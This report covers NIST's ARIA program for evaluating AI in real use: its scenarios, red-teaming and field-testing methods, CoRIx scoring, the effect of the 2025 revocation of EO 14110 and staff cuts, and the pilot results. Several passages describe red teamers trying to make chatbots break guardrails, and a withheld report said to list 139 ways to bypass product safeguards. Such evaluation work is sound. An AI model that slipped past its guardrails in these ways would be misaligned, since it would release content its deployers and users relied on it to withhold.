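# What happened to NIST's ARIA program under the second Trump administration

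## What ARIA was, and what the revocation of Executive Order 14110 changed

Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) is a research program of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce. NIST launched it in May 2024 to study what happens when people use AI systems, rather than how well the systems score on tests. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's main order on AI. The revocation ended an assignment that ARIA had helped NIST fulfill. The program's lead has since left the agency, but NIST was still publishing under the ARIA name in September 2026.

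NIST works on measurement and standards and is not a regulator. Its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), which runs ARIA, has for decades organized open evaluations in fields such as biometrics and information retrieval. Researchers and companies submit their systems, ITL runs them all on the same tasks and data, and NIST publishes the results. One series, on recognizing speakers by voice, goes back to 1996. ARIA works on similar terms. NIST (2024) explained that it does not choose which systems to test and tests only those their owners submit. Reva Schwartz, the research scientist who led the program, told *On Point*, an interview series from the defense technology association AFCEA, that ARIA was not meant for oversight, reporting or certification. Because ARIA compels nobody to take part, it needs little legal power behind it, which affects how much the revocation could change.

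### How ARIA tests an application

ARIA grew out of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), the voluntary guidance on managing AI risk that NIST released in January 2023. The framework's "measure" function recommends that organizations track the risks of their AI with both quantitative and qualitative methods, and NIST's launch announcement presented ARIA as a way to put that function into practice. The framework treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences are. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters et al., 2024) argued that ordinary benchmarks give poor evidence of either. A benchmark can show that a model produces a bad answer, but not whether anyone would have seen that answer in normal use, believed it, or acted on it.

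ARIA had people use applications in set scenarios and recorded the results. For the pilot, ARIA 0.1, NIST wrote three scenarios, each a harmless proxy for a more serious risk. In "TV Spoilers", a chatbot has to discuss a series without revealing the plot, a proxy for protecting private or dangerous information. In "Meal Planner", it has to provide recipes that fit a person's needs, a proxy for harmful bias in personalized advice. In "Pathfinder", it has to give travel directions, a proxy for the confident falsehoods that language models sometimes produce. A chatbot that withholds spoilers may not also protect medical records. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledged this uncertainty and planned to check in every evaluation series how well the proxies matched the real risks.

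Each situation has a guardrail, a rule on what the application may tell the user and what it must withhold. An application breaks the rule if it releases prohibited content or withholds permitted content, so a chatbot that refuses every request also fails.

Every application then goes through three kinds of testing, which are easiest to follow with the TV example:

- In model testing, software sends the chatbot scripted prompts. One of the pilot's prompts asked for the plot of *Friends* with no spoilers past a particular episode.
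- In red teaming, people try to trick the chatbot into giving away the ending, or into withholding information that would spoil nothing.
- In field testing, people who just want to learn about a series talk to the chatbot in the ordinary way and afterwards fill in a questionnaire about it.

Field testing was supposed to cover what ARIA's scripted tests and red teaming miss, possibly with several thousand participants over multiple sessions. NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) says that scripted tests cannot capture what people expect from a system or how they interpret its output, and that red teaming cannot establish whether the failures it provokes occur in regular use. Field testing is also the expensive part, because NIST has to recruit the participants and clear the tests under its rules for research on human subjects.

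Trained annotators read the resulting conversations and judge, among other things, whether the application broke its guardrail. Their judgements and the testers' questionnaire answers feed into a scoring instrument, the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which produces a tree of scores from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. In the version Schwartz and colleagues sketched for the pilot, the lower branches mostly average the answers beneath them. Near the top, the application's score for a given risk is its worst result among the three kinds of testing, so a good result in one kind cannot offset a bad result in another.

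ARIA was an ambitious program for a small group. Technical.ly, a technology news site, reported in 2024 that about 20 people would contribute, including federal staff, outside associates and students, and that nobody worked on ARIA full-time. The pilot was to run from that summer into early autumn, with a "full ARIA test" to follow in 2025. Elham Tabassi, then NIST's chief AI advisor, told the site that later rounds would cover other uses and kinds of AI besides language models. By late 2024 the schedule had changed. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* slides listed the pilot's first phase in October, a workshop in Washington on 12 November, a second phase in December and the first full evaluation in spring 2025. The pilot was therefore running later than planned before the presidency changed hands, so not every delay after January 2025 can be attributed to the new administration.

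### ARIA's legal footing

An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch, and a later president can withdraw it. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It was unusually broad, with more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal bodies (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024, *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*).

The part of the order that concerns ARIA is section 4.1(a)(i), which the Federal Register published in *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to establish guidelines and best practices for AI. Under item (C), this included "launching an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities". Biden asked for a focus on capabilities that could cause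 harm, such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

NIST said in its 2024 FAQ that ARIA was one of several evaluation initiatives that "partially" addressed item (C). "Partially" seems right, because spoilers, recipes and travel plans are quite different from cyberattacks and pathogens, even as proxies. NIST's web page on its assignments under the order listed ARIA beside a challenge on generative AI, a software tool called Dioptra for measuring how attacks degrade an AI system, and draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. The draft guidance covered biological weapons and offensive cyber operations, which made it much closer to the examples Biden had given.

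However, there is also evidence that ARIA's link to the order was more than a formality. On an earlier page about the same assignments, which invited public comments until 2 February 2024, NIST had already promised evaluations of AI risk in the context of real-world use, essentially describing ARIA months before its launch without naming it. When the program launched, Gina Raimondo, Biden's Secretary of Commerce, presented it as part of her department's response to the order.

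Item (C) gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to launch an initiative. NIST announced ARIA on 28 May 2024. By the time Trump revoked the order, almost six months after the deadline, NIST had launched several initiatives. For ARIA, then, Trump withdrew an instruction that NIST had already mostly carried out.

NIST also had a mandate from Congress, which no president can repeal by order. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021, added a section on AI to the statute that governs the agency. Under the U.S. Code, NIST "shall" advance standards, guidelines and "associated methods and techniques" for AI, and shall support standards for testing AI systems for bias. The director "may" support measurement research for trustworthy AI, including "auditing mechanisms and benchmarks" for accuracy, transparency and safety. That wording closely resembles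 item (C) of Biden's order, which came almost three years later. In 2022, the CHIPS and Science Act authorized the director to set up testbeds to examine the conditions under which AI systems fail. The same section is the basis for the AI RMF.

These provisions seem to cover everything in ARIA. But Congress only required NIST to work on AI standards and methods in general ("shall"), and allowed it to run benchmarks and testbeds ("may"). The statute doesn't mention ARIA or require NIST to test chatbots on members of the public. Item (C) came closest to directly ordering NIST to run an evaluation program, and once it was gone, ARIA's survival depended on how NIST's leadership chose to use its staff and budget.

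In the same section, Congress authorized annual funding for NIST's AI work, rising from $64 million in fiscal year 2021 to $93.7 million in fiscal year 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025. The statute sets no amount for later years. This lapse does not cancel the duties and powers in the rest of the section, and Congress often keeps funding programs after their authorizations expire.

### The two orders of January 2025

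Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January through "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" (Federal Register, 2025), which withdrew dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda at once. Executive Order 14110 is listed between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The opening section contains complaints about diversity programs, border policy and climate policy, but no reason related to AI.

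Revoking an order does not automatically undo what agencies did under it. The revoking order separately directed the heads of two White House bodies, the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, to review all federal actions taken under the listed orders and to take steps to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate".

Three days later Trump signed a second order that dealt with AI alone. Executive Order 14179, which the Federal Register published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Section 5(a) set up another review, and this is the provision that could have reached ARIA. It had three steps:

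1. Three White House officials (the president's science adviser, the special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser) were to go through everything that agencies had done "pursuant to" Executive Order 14110, together with the agency heads they thought relevant.
2. They were to identify any action that was inconsistent with the new policy or an obstacle to it.
3. The heads of the agencies responsible were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

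ARIA and NIST do not appear in this second order. It required the White House budget office to revise two named memoranda within 60 days. Both January orders also contain a standard clause that nothing in them impairs the authority a law grants to an agency, which for NIST includes its authority under the 2020 Act.

### Whether the revocation ended ARIA

Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not remove ARIA's basis, even though NIST had tied the program to Biden's order. ARIA lost one assignment, which it had only ever met in part. NIST kept its authority under the statute to do the same work, and could have started ARIA even if Biden had never signed the order.

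The January review is a more serious reason to think that ARIA was in danger. Given NIST's "yes" in the FAQ and Raimondo's statement at the launch, an official could reasonably have counted ARIA as an action taken under the old order. Someone looking for programs to cut could also easily have picked ARIA for its content. Trump's second order called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and two of the four qualities NIST planned to score in the pilot were fairness with harmful bias managed and being accessible and inclusive.

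However, no public document shows that anyone cut ARIA. NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, a web page last updated on 27 March 2026, marks Executive Order 14110 as rescinded and mentions the review, but gives no outcome and does not refer to ARIA. These omissions are weak evidence by themselves, because section 5(a) did not require the officials to publish their findings. They may have looked at ARIA and left it alone, asked for changes in private, or never considered it.

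NIST's later actions are better evidence. It updated the ARIA launch announcement on 6 February 2025, two weeks after the second order, and left in Raimondo's praise of Biden's order. NIST's publications database lists a report on the ARIA pilot from 13 November 2025 and a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations from 18 September 2026. Between those dates, NIST (2026) presented ARIA to its outside advisory committee as one of ITL's two examples of evaluation research, in slides dated 27 March. In them, NIST ties the program to a new source of support, a recommendation on the science of evaluating AI models in the AI Action Plan that the White House released in July 2025. NIST would be unlikely to present ARIA this way if it had suspended or rescinded the program.

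The same plan may still affect ARIA indirectly, because it calls on NIST to revise the AI RMF and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In March 2026 NIST still listed the revised framework as upcoming work. ARIA takes its definition of risk from the framework, and CoRIx was eventually to score all seven of the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI, so revising the framework could change what ARIA measures.

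The full evaluation was planned for spring 2025, but when NIST (2025) reported on ARIA that November, it was still reporting on the 2024 pilot and described further work on CoRIx as yet to come. Neither January order required that delay. ARIA had always relied on the part-time work of about 20 people, several of them from outside the government, so a staff shortage could stall it even if no one rescinded it.

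## Staff cuts at NIST and the departure of ARIA's leaders

More than 700 people left NIST in 2025. ITL, the laboratory that runs ARIA, lost about 89 employees, close to a quarter of its staff. Elham Tabassi, who headed the part of NIST that ARIA belonged to, had left for a think tank by March, and Reva Schwartz, who led ARIA, had moved to another organization by May. Most of ARIA's federal researchers were named on the pilot report that November, but three of its four outside associates were not.

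### The cuts of 2025

Reports of the cuts began on 19 February 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to fire up to roughly 500 probationary staff. Probation at US agencies typically covers an employee's first year. Meyer's *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (2025) put NIST's workforce at about 3,400, so the plan would have removed up to about one in seven employees. Some of Bloomberg's sources cautioned that the number was not final.

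The dismissals that followed were much smaller. On 3 March the Commerce Department fired 73 probationary employees at NIST. Axios (2025) reported that 42 worked in the offices handling the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds semiconductor manufacturing, and that none were technical staff. ARIA's team consisted of researchers and programmers, so it probably lost nobody in this round.

In mid-March a federal judge in Maryland ordered several agencies to reinstate their fired probationary staff, and AIP's *The Week of March 17, 2025* (2025) lists NIST among them. Bloomberg Law's *Commerce Moves to Reinstate Terminated Employees Per Court Order* (2025) reported that Commerce complied but put the returning employees on administrative leave. In April an appeals court allowed the firings to resume, according to Michigan Public's *Appeals court clears the way for Trump to fire probationary federal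 workers* (2025), and within about a week Commerce was dismissing people again. QOSHE's *Commerce refires probationary employees as court order lifts* (2025) names the department's weather and ocean agency in that second round but not NIST, so it is unclear how many of the 73 were dismissed a second time.

Most of the people who left NIST in 2025 were not part of this dispute. The government's deferred resignation program let employees resign and keep drawing full pay for some months, generally until 30 September. Only about 80 of the more than 700 people who left NIST took that offer, according to APS News (2026). Those resignations and the 73 dismissals account for less than a quarter of the total. NIST also offered early retirement and payments for leaving voluntarily, but there is no public breakdown of how the others left.

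Cybersecurity Dive reported in more detail on ITL's Computer Security Division, whose work includes encryption standards. The division had 95 federal employees in February 2025 and lost more than 20% of them that spring through deferred resignation, early retirement and buyouts. Its chief, Matthew Scholl, left on 30 April. These employees were not ARIA staff, but their departures show how a NIST team could lose its most senior members without anyone being fired.

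ITL's director, Kevin Stine, told an advisory board on 21 January 2026 that the laboratory as a whole had 289 staff and had lost about 89 over the previous year, according to CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). If ITL hired nobody during that time, it had about 378 staff a year earlier. Stine said the shortage was forcing ITL to focus on fewer things, with emerging technologies, NIST's new strategy and the administration's priorities coming first.

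ARIA could reasonably be counted on that list because it is an AI program, but it still has to compete for staff. At the same meeting, David Hawes, who manages NIST's program for validating encryption products, said his backlog would be much shorter if the agency had not lost so many staff. NIST was unlikely to get more money to help, since the spending bill then before Congress would cut another $13 million from its laboratories.

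### Who left ARIA

Tabassi, NIST's chief AI advisor, had spoken for ARIA in the press in 2024. Brookings (2025), the Washington think tank, announced on 30 January 2025 that she would lead its AI and emerging technology work from 10 March. The announcement came almost three weeks before the first reports of mass firings at NIST, so those firings cannot explain her move. Her departure mattered to ARIA because she led NIST's AI Innovation Lab. *Real World Matters*, NIST's 2024 slides, describes ARIA as a program of that lab. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, had also left at the start of the year, so in February 2025 the agency had no permanent director to decide on ARIA's future.

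No public source says when or why Schwartz left NIST. The program's design document still lists her at NIST on 20 December 2024. By May 2025 she was publishing from Civitaas Insights, an AI evaluation organization she co-founded, so she left between those dates. A copy of NIST's staff directory from April 2026 does not list her. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, an interview from March 2026, the interviewer introduced her as ARIA's founder and asked about her time at NIST. She talked about measuring risk but did not discuss why she had left.

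Schwartz was probably not one of the 73 people fired in March. Axios reported that no technical staff were among them, and she was a research scientist. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted in 2024 that she had helped with the AI RMF, which came out in January 2023, so she had also been at NIST too long to be on probation as a new hire. She may have resigned for reasons of her own or taken one of the government's offers.

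Gabriella Waters, who worked on making ARIA's evaluations consistent with one another, also appears to have been at Civitaas in May 2025. She was a NIST associate affiliated with the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, not a federal employee. NIST's staffing figures count only employees, so they would not include the loss of an associate like her.

### The names on ARIA's publications

Nobody has published a list of ARIA's current staff. The closest substitute is to compare the bylines on three documents: the design document by Schwartz and colleagues; the pilot report, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025); and the September 2026 planning manual, whose authors are listed in NIST's publications database. The roles in the table come from the 2024 slides.

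| Person | Role in 2024 | Design document, December 2024 | Pilot report, November 2025 | Manual, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reva Schwartz | Program lead | NIST | – | – |
| Jonathan Fiscus | Evaluation and model testing lead | NIST | Yes | – |
| Theodore Jensen | Field testing lead | NIST | Yes | Yes |
| Razvan Amironesei | Annotation lead | NIST | Yes | Yes |
| Craig Greenberg | Scoring | NIST | Yes | Yes |
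| Kristen Greene | Field testing | NIST | Yes | Yes |
| Afzal Godil | Model testing | NIST | Yes | – |
| Noah Schulman | Software | NIST | Yes | – |
| Patrick Hall | Red teaming | Associate | Yes | Yes |
| Gabriella Waters | Evaluation harmonization | Associate | – | – |
| Shomik Jain | Cross-team support | Associate | – | – |
| Anya Jones | Psychometrics | Associate | – | – |
| Mark Przybocki | – | – | – | Yes |
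| Monica Kodwani | – | – | – | Yes |

All the NIST employees named on the design document except Schwartz, seven of eight, are also named on the pilot report. Of the four associates, only Hall is. The people responsible for each of the three kinds of testing, for annotation and for scoring were all still there. ARIA had lost its leader and its specialist in psychometrics, the science of measuring things like attitudes and abilities. This left a significant gap in a program that turns questionnaire answers into scores, though the team kept enough people to analyze the data it had already collected.

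By September 2026, only five of the original 12 authors remained. One of the two new authors is Mark Przybocki, who joined NIST in 1993 and is chief of ITL's Information Access Division, according to NIST's *Mark A. Przybocki (Fed)*. He has also explained the program to the press, in GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, much as Schwartz and Tabassi did in 2024. His position and long record in language evaluations give ARIA some standing inside ITL, but he also has to run the division.

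These lists are weak evidence of who works at NIST. Hall is listed on all three documents and was an outside associate at the time of the first. Someone who worked on the pilot in 2024 could have left NIST and still be listed on the report a year later. A missing name does not mean that a person has left, either. Fiscus, Godil and Schulman worked on model testing and software, and may have had no part in writing a manual on how to plan an evaluation. The evidence for Amironesei is slightly better, because NIST's database labels him a federal employee on the page that lists the 2026 manual, but agencies do not always keep such labels up to date.

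Schwartz's absence from the pilot report is more significant, because she was leading the program when the pilot began and had been first author of its design. The most likely explanation is that she had left before her colleagues wrote the report. The report's reference list still includes NIST's two main ARIA documents from 2024, both with Schwartz as first author.

### What the leavers did next

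Schwartz and Waters kept working on the problem that ARIA was meant to solve. In May 2025 they and 15 co-authors published *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), a position paper that called for a new way of evaluating AI. Three of the co-authors, Hall, Jain and Rumman Chowdhury, had also worked on ARIA's 2024 documents. Chowdhury, of the organization Humane Intelligence, had helped write the pilot plan, and Hall continued to publish with NIST.

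The paper sorts the effects of AI by how far they are from the system's output. First-order effects are properties of the output itself, such as whether an answer is accurate or offensive. Second-order effects are the longer-term results of people using the system, and third-order effects are broader changes in society. The authors argue, much as ARIA's designers had, that benchmarks deal almost entirely with first-order effects. Benchmarks cannot establish, for example, whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work.

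To study such effects, *Reality Check* proposes starting with the people who have a stake in the outcome. They and the evaluators define the problem, the result they want, and what would probably happen without the evaluation. They also agree on precise descriptions of vague concepts, such as abusive language. Evaluators then use red teaming and field testing, with the same division of labor as in ARIA.

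The main difference from ARIA is how far the evaluators look beyond the conversation. ARIA was to start with risks researchers could observe directly when someone used an application, and the design document left wider effects, such as those on the workforce, for a possible later stage. In the pilot, NIST used a questionnaire to ask field testers how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip the chatbot had recommended. Their answers, given right after the conversation, recorded what they intended to do. Finding out what they actually did, and whether they came to rely on the chatbot, would require following them for longer.

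That would be valuable but much harder to do well, because the further an effect is from the output, the more other causes could have produced it. The paper acknowledges that the variety in how people use AI creates almost endless complications for any evaluation, and it lists reproducibility among the unsolved problems. It makes a good case that the evidence is missing but does not show that its approach can supply it.

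In March 2026 Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, set out a more concrete plan. The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) has its base at Virginia State University, where Waters now works. Its central idea is what Waters calls "user entropy", the variation in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and fit a tool into their work. Tests of models usually treat this variation as noise and try to remove it, whereas FRAME sets out to measure it. The method has two parts:

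- In the testing sandbox, large panels of people use commercial AI systems remotely to carry out set tasks. They describe how they used the tool, whether they adapted it to some other purpose, and whether they gave up on it.
- The metrics hub turns those accounts into regular indicators of how useful a system is, how much friction it causes, and how resilient it is.

Schwartz and Waters liken existing benchmarks to clinical trials, and they want to add something like the monitoring of a drug once the public is taking it. One of their examples is a study of generative AI in a workplace. Researchers who observed the employees found them juggling more tasks and doing more intense, fragmented work, whereas benchmark scores might have led a manager to expect productivity gains.

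FRAME most resembles ARIA's field testing, expanded into a separate program. It also uses harmless proxy tasks, so there is the same doubt about how well they match the real risks. Schwartz and Waters present FRAME as a complement to benchmarks and adversarial testing, whereas ARIA did all three kinds of testing itself. ARIA's index measures risk, while FRAME's indicators are also meant to help an organization judge whether a tool is worth having.

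NIST supplied ARIA's testers, annotators and scoring, whereas sponsoring organizations pay for FRAME. FRAME therefore does not depend on federal budgets or hiring, but the arrangement lets the sponsors influence what it studies. FRAME can also test commercial products without waiting for their makers to volunteer them, which ARIA could not. In March 2026 Schwartz and Waters were still building FRAME's infrastructure, four months after their former colleagues at NIST had published results from ARIA's pilot.

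## The pilot's results: what NIST published and what it reportedly withheld

NIST published its report on the ARIA pilot in November 2025, roughly a year after the testing. Its detailed scores cover three chatbots and measure one quality, although NIST had planned to measure four. NIST never published a second report, on an October 2024 event where members of the public attacked commercial AI products. Anonymous sources told the press that officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. If so, they made that decision while Biden was still president.

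### The people and conversations behind the results

Five organizations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei and colleagues. Each application addressed one or more of the three scenarios: TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder.

For model testing, NIST lists only 16 scripted prompts: three about *Friends*, five about a trip to Baltimore, and eight about making hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. The meal requirements keep changing across the prompts and include a vegetarian version, one that costs under $50, and one for a person with celiac disease.

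The pilot also had few human testers. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), a paper by five of the pilot's researchers, reports that 51 red teamers and 19 field testers were behind the published scores. NIST had considered using several thousand field testers. Nineteen are enough to test whether the procedure works, but not to establish how often a risk occurs in ordinary use.

Seven annotators read 508 conversations and made 1,582 annotations. Of these, 964 dealt with whether the application had broken its guardrail and 391 with how useful the conversation was. Only 227 covered other questions, such as the quality of the content and the style of the replies, because under the design document by Schwartz and colleagues, annotators were to answer those questions only for conversations in which they had found a violation.

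Deciding whether an application had broken its guardrail was difficult. In the first round, annotators answered "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times. In the other 334 cases, about a third, they either could not tell or had answered an earlier question in a way that ruled out a verdict. Annotators then discussed hard cases in a calibration stage, where the design called for them to settle disagreements by consensus. After calibration, NIST reported 49 violations and 218 non-violations.

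The calibrated violation rate was 18%, compared with 29% of the clear answers in the first round. The 508 conversations include those in which red teamers were trying to cause violations, so neither figure is the failure rate an ordinary user should expect. The calibrated verdicts also cover at most 267 conversations, just over half of the total.

### How NIST calculated a score

NIST combined the annotations and questionnaire answers in CoRIx, where 10 is the highest risk. Greenberg and colleagues published the pilot's CoRIx scores two months before the official report and explained the arithmetic. The score for Application A, a travel planner built on a proprietary language model, works like this:

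1. For the red-teaming conversations, annotators' answers to eight questions average 3.52. The lowest of the eight scores is 2.11, for whether the application worked as claimed, and the highest is 4.98, for unnatural dialogue.
2. The red teamers' own answers average 2.24. This combines 1.98 for the number of successful attacks and 2.50 for irrelevant information.
3. The red-teaming score is the mean of 3.52 and 2.24, which is 2.88.
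4. The same method gives 2.36 for field testing. Model testing has no human tester to fill in a questionnaire, so its score of 0.72 comes from annotators alone.
5. The overall score is the highest of the three, so it is also 2.88.

*Branching Out* describes the same calculation, except that in field testing NIST took the median of the testers' scores instead of the mean. The table shows the results for all three applications in the published examples.

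| | A: Pathfinder | B: TV Spoilers | C: Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model testing** (annotators only) | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| **Red teaming** | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| **Field testing** | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| **Overall** | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Application C, a meal planner built on a fine-tuned open-source model, has the worst overall score, and all of it comes from the scripted prompts. In normal use, people gave it a 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues say the users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, C may handle single automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. They also warn that C's high scores in model testing come from small samples.

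The wording of the prompts somewhat supports the last two explanations. Several of the meal prompts read like later turns in a conversation. One begins "Actually, this is what I meant", and another is a question about why the ingredients do not include cheese. If the software sent each of these separately, even a good chatbot could have answered them poorly.

The overall score is the worst (highest) of the three results, so a single unreliable result can determine it. When samples are small, the overall score will also tend to be too high, because the highest of three scores is often the one that chance raised most.

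Application B, an open-source model with rules against spoilers, shows how much the choice of method matters. Its overall score of 4.29 comes from field testing, where the testers' score was 5.00. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the 5.00 may indicate dissatisfied users. However, most of the questions behind it used a seven-point scale whose midpoint converts to exactly 5.00, so the testers may just have been neutral. If NIST had used the mean of the testers' scores, B's field-testing score would have been about 3.46, and red teaming would have set the overall score at 3.55.

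Some of the annotators' questions barely distinguished between the applications. For low-value information, all three scored 4.69 in red teaming, and either 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. Greenberg and colleagues list superfluous content among the pilot's recurring risks. It seems more likely that the question measured little about the individual applications than that three different chatbots padded their answers to the same degree on three different tasks. Only two annotators worked on this category, and they made 65 annotations in the whole pilot.

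If annotators followed the design document, the content and dialogue scores also cover only conversations that had already gone wrong. The average still gives these scores the same weight as the others. Without them, the annotators' red-teaming score for Application A would fall from 3.52 to 3.04.

### Why the scores cannot rank the applications

NIST warns that comparisons between the three applications "are not meaningful" because each one did a different task. Readers can't tell from the scores whether A did better than C because it is a better chatbot or because planning a trip is easier than planning a meal.

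NIST probably could have published scores for applications that did the same task. With seven applications and only three scenarios, at least three applications must have shared a scenario. Greenberg and colleagues explain that they presented three different models on three different tasks to prevent rankings, because the pilot's methods did not yet account for measurement uncertainty. Without an estimate of that uncertainty, nobody can tell whether a gap between two scores is real or due to chance.

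This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the pilot did not provide the comparison of many systems on the same task that NIST's evaluations usually offer. It also left outsiders with little information for choosing between products.

Even if two applications performed the same task and their scores were precise, CoRIx would not always rank them. Greenberg and colleagues count one application as less risky than another only if none of its scores is higher anywhere in the tree of scores. Application A has a lower overall score than B and a lower score in each kind of testing. But A's field testers rated it less accurate than B's field testers rated B (3.33 against 1.67), so neither would count as less risky than the other.

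CoRIx is therefore more useful for finding an application's problems than for choosing the best one. For example, a developer could learn from A's results that its replies sounded unnatural and that annotators still found guardrail violations.

### One quality out of four

Schwartz and colleagues planned for CoRIx to measure ten qualities eventually, starting with four in the pilot. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* slides list the four as valid and reliable, safe, fair with harmful bias managed, and accessible and inclusive. NIST scored only the first. In the pilot, validity meant how well an application's output met the requirements of its intended use.

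Greenberg and colleagues mention this restriction without explaining it, and the pilot report's abstract and conclusion contain no explanation either. Politics is one possible reason, since two of the three missing qualities concern fairness and inclusion, and by the time the report came out the White House had told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF.

But a technical explanation fits the evidence better. NIST decided which questions would count toward which quality only after testing ended. Neither the red teamers' questionnaire nor the field testers' asks about fairness or accessibility, and the red teaming took place in September and October 2024, before the election. Measuring bias would also have required comparing how an application treated different groups of users, which is hardly possible with 19 field testers. A few scripted prompts touched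 on accessibility, such as one about a traveler in a wheelchair, but not enough to support a score.

The missing safety score is harder to explain this way. NIST asked field testers whether the application had broken its guardrail, and Greenberg and colleagues label that item "unsafe", but they counted the answers toward validity and reliability. NIST may have thought that one or two questions were too few for a separate score.

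While designing the next evaluation, NIST plans to match its questions to the qualities it wants to measure. It is also working on ways to estimate uncertainty and considering giving some answers more weight than others. These plans address several of the pilot's main weaknesses but do not include a date for another round of testing.

### The data NIST promised

In 2024 NIST said it would provide output from all three kinds of testing after the pilot. Outside researchers were to use it in a "mini challenge" to develop better measures of AI's effects on society. That December, Schwartz and colleagues wrote that NIST planned to anonymize the conversations and release them publicly after each evaluation series.

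There is no sign that this happened. In June 2026 the program's resources page, NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, offered planning documents, slides and a workshop recording, but no conversations. It did not list the pilot report either, so NIST may have stopped updating the page.

Greenberg and colleagues released the code that calculates CoRIx scores, but with example data instead of the pilot's own, citing protections for human subjects. This is a good reason to be careful with conversations and questionnaires from real people, but it does not apply to model testing, where software sent the prompts. NIST also had agreements with the participating organizations on how to handle AI-generated data, and these may have limited what it could publish.

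As a result, outsiders can check NIST's arithmetic but not the judgements behind it. They cannot read a conversation to judge whether the chatbot revealed a spoiler, or find out why annotators changed their minds about so many violations.

### The public red teaming of autumn 2024

Many more people signed up for red teaming than the 51 whose answers fed into the published scores. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online exercise that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with the ARIA pilot in September and October 2024. The exercise was open to U.S. residents aged 18 or over, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make three language models break their guardrails in ARIA's three scenarios. Schwartz, ARIA's former lead, co-wrote the paper.

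The 30 highest scorers in the online exercise qualified for an in-person event on 24–26 October 2024 at the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) in Arlington, Virginia. There, the red teamers worked in two teams to test products from four companies that had applied to take part.

In this second event, the red teamers looked for real risks in office software that used generative AI, whereas the rest of the pilot used harmless proxies such as spoilers. They worked through six categories of risk based on NIST AI 600-1, the agency's 2024 supplement to the AI RMF on generative AI. They also had to judge whether that document was useful as a guide for red teaming, so the event could have tested NIST's guidance as well as the companies' products.

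Kennedy and colleagues name NIST as their partner for the online exercise, but for CAMLIS they mention only an "undisclosed" US government partner. That partner was almost certainly NIST too. Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* reported in August 2024 that NIST and Humane Intelligence were jointly launching the competition, with CAMLIS as its second round. *Red Teaming 2*, a blog post by one of the people invited to Arlington, describes meeting staff there from NIST, the government's cybersecurity agency and the White House science office. The organizers did not name a partner that the press had already identified, which suggests that the event had become sensitive by 2025.

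### The report that never came out

The same blogger wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the participants had produced a report on the vulnerabilities they found and nobody ever published it. The blogger dates this to January 2025. The post is first-hand evidence that the report existed, but the blogger only hints at why it was not published, inviting readers to draw their own conclusions.

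The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* gives a fuller account, based on reporting by WIRED. Participants found 139 new ways to bypass the safeguards of products including Meta's Llama model and a video-avatar generator from Synthesia. They also found some of the risk categories in NIST AI 600-1 too vague to use. Several people familiar with the matter said the report stayed unpublished to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

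If the sources are right that the administration was still "incoming", officials made the decision before 20 January 2025, under Biden, and no order from Trump can have caused it. They would have been guessing what the next administration would object to. One anonymous participant suspected that the objection was to topics related to diversity, equity and inclusion, but The Decoder cites nothing that confirms this. The new leadership could have released the report at any time after 20 January, so it is partly responsible for the report's continued absence.

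Politics may not be the whole explanation. A former NIST staff member told WIRED that publishing this kind of study had already been "very difficult" under Biden. The report also described weaknesses in four companies' products, which would have called for caution under any president. Only anonymous sources have claimed a political motive, and no internal document or named official has confirmed it.

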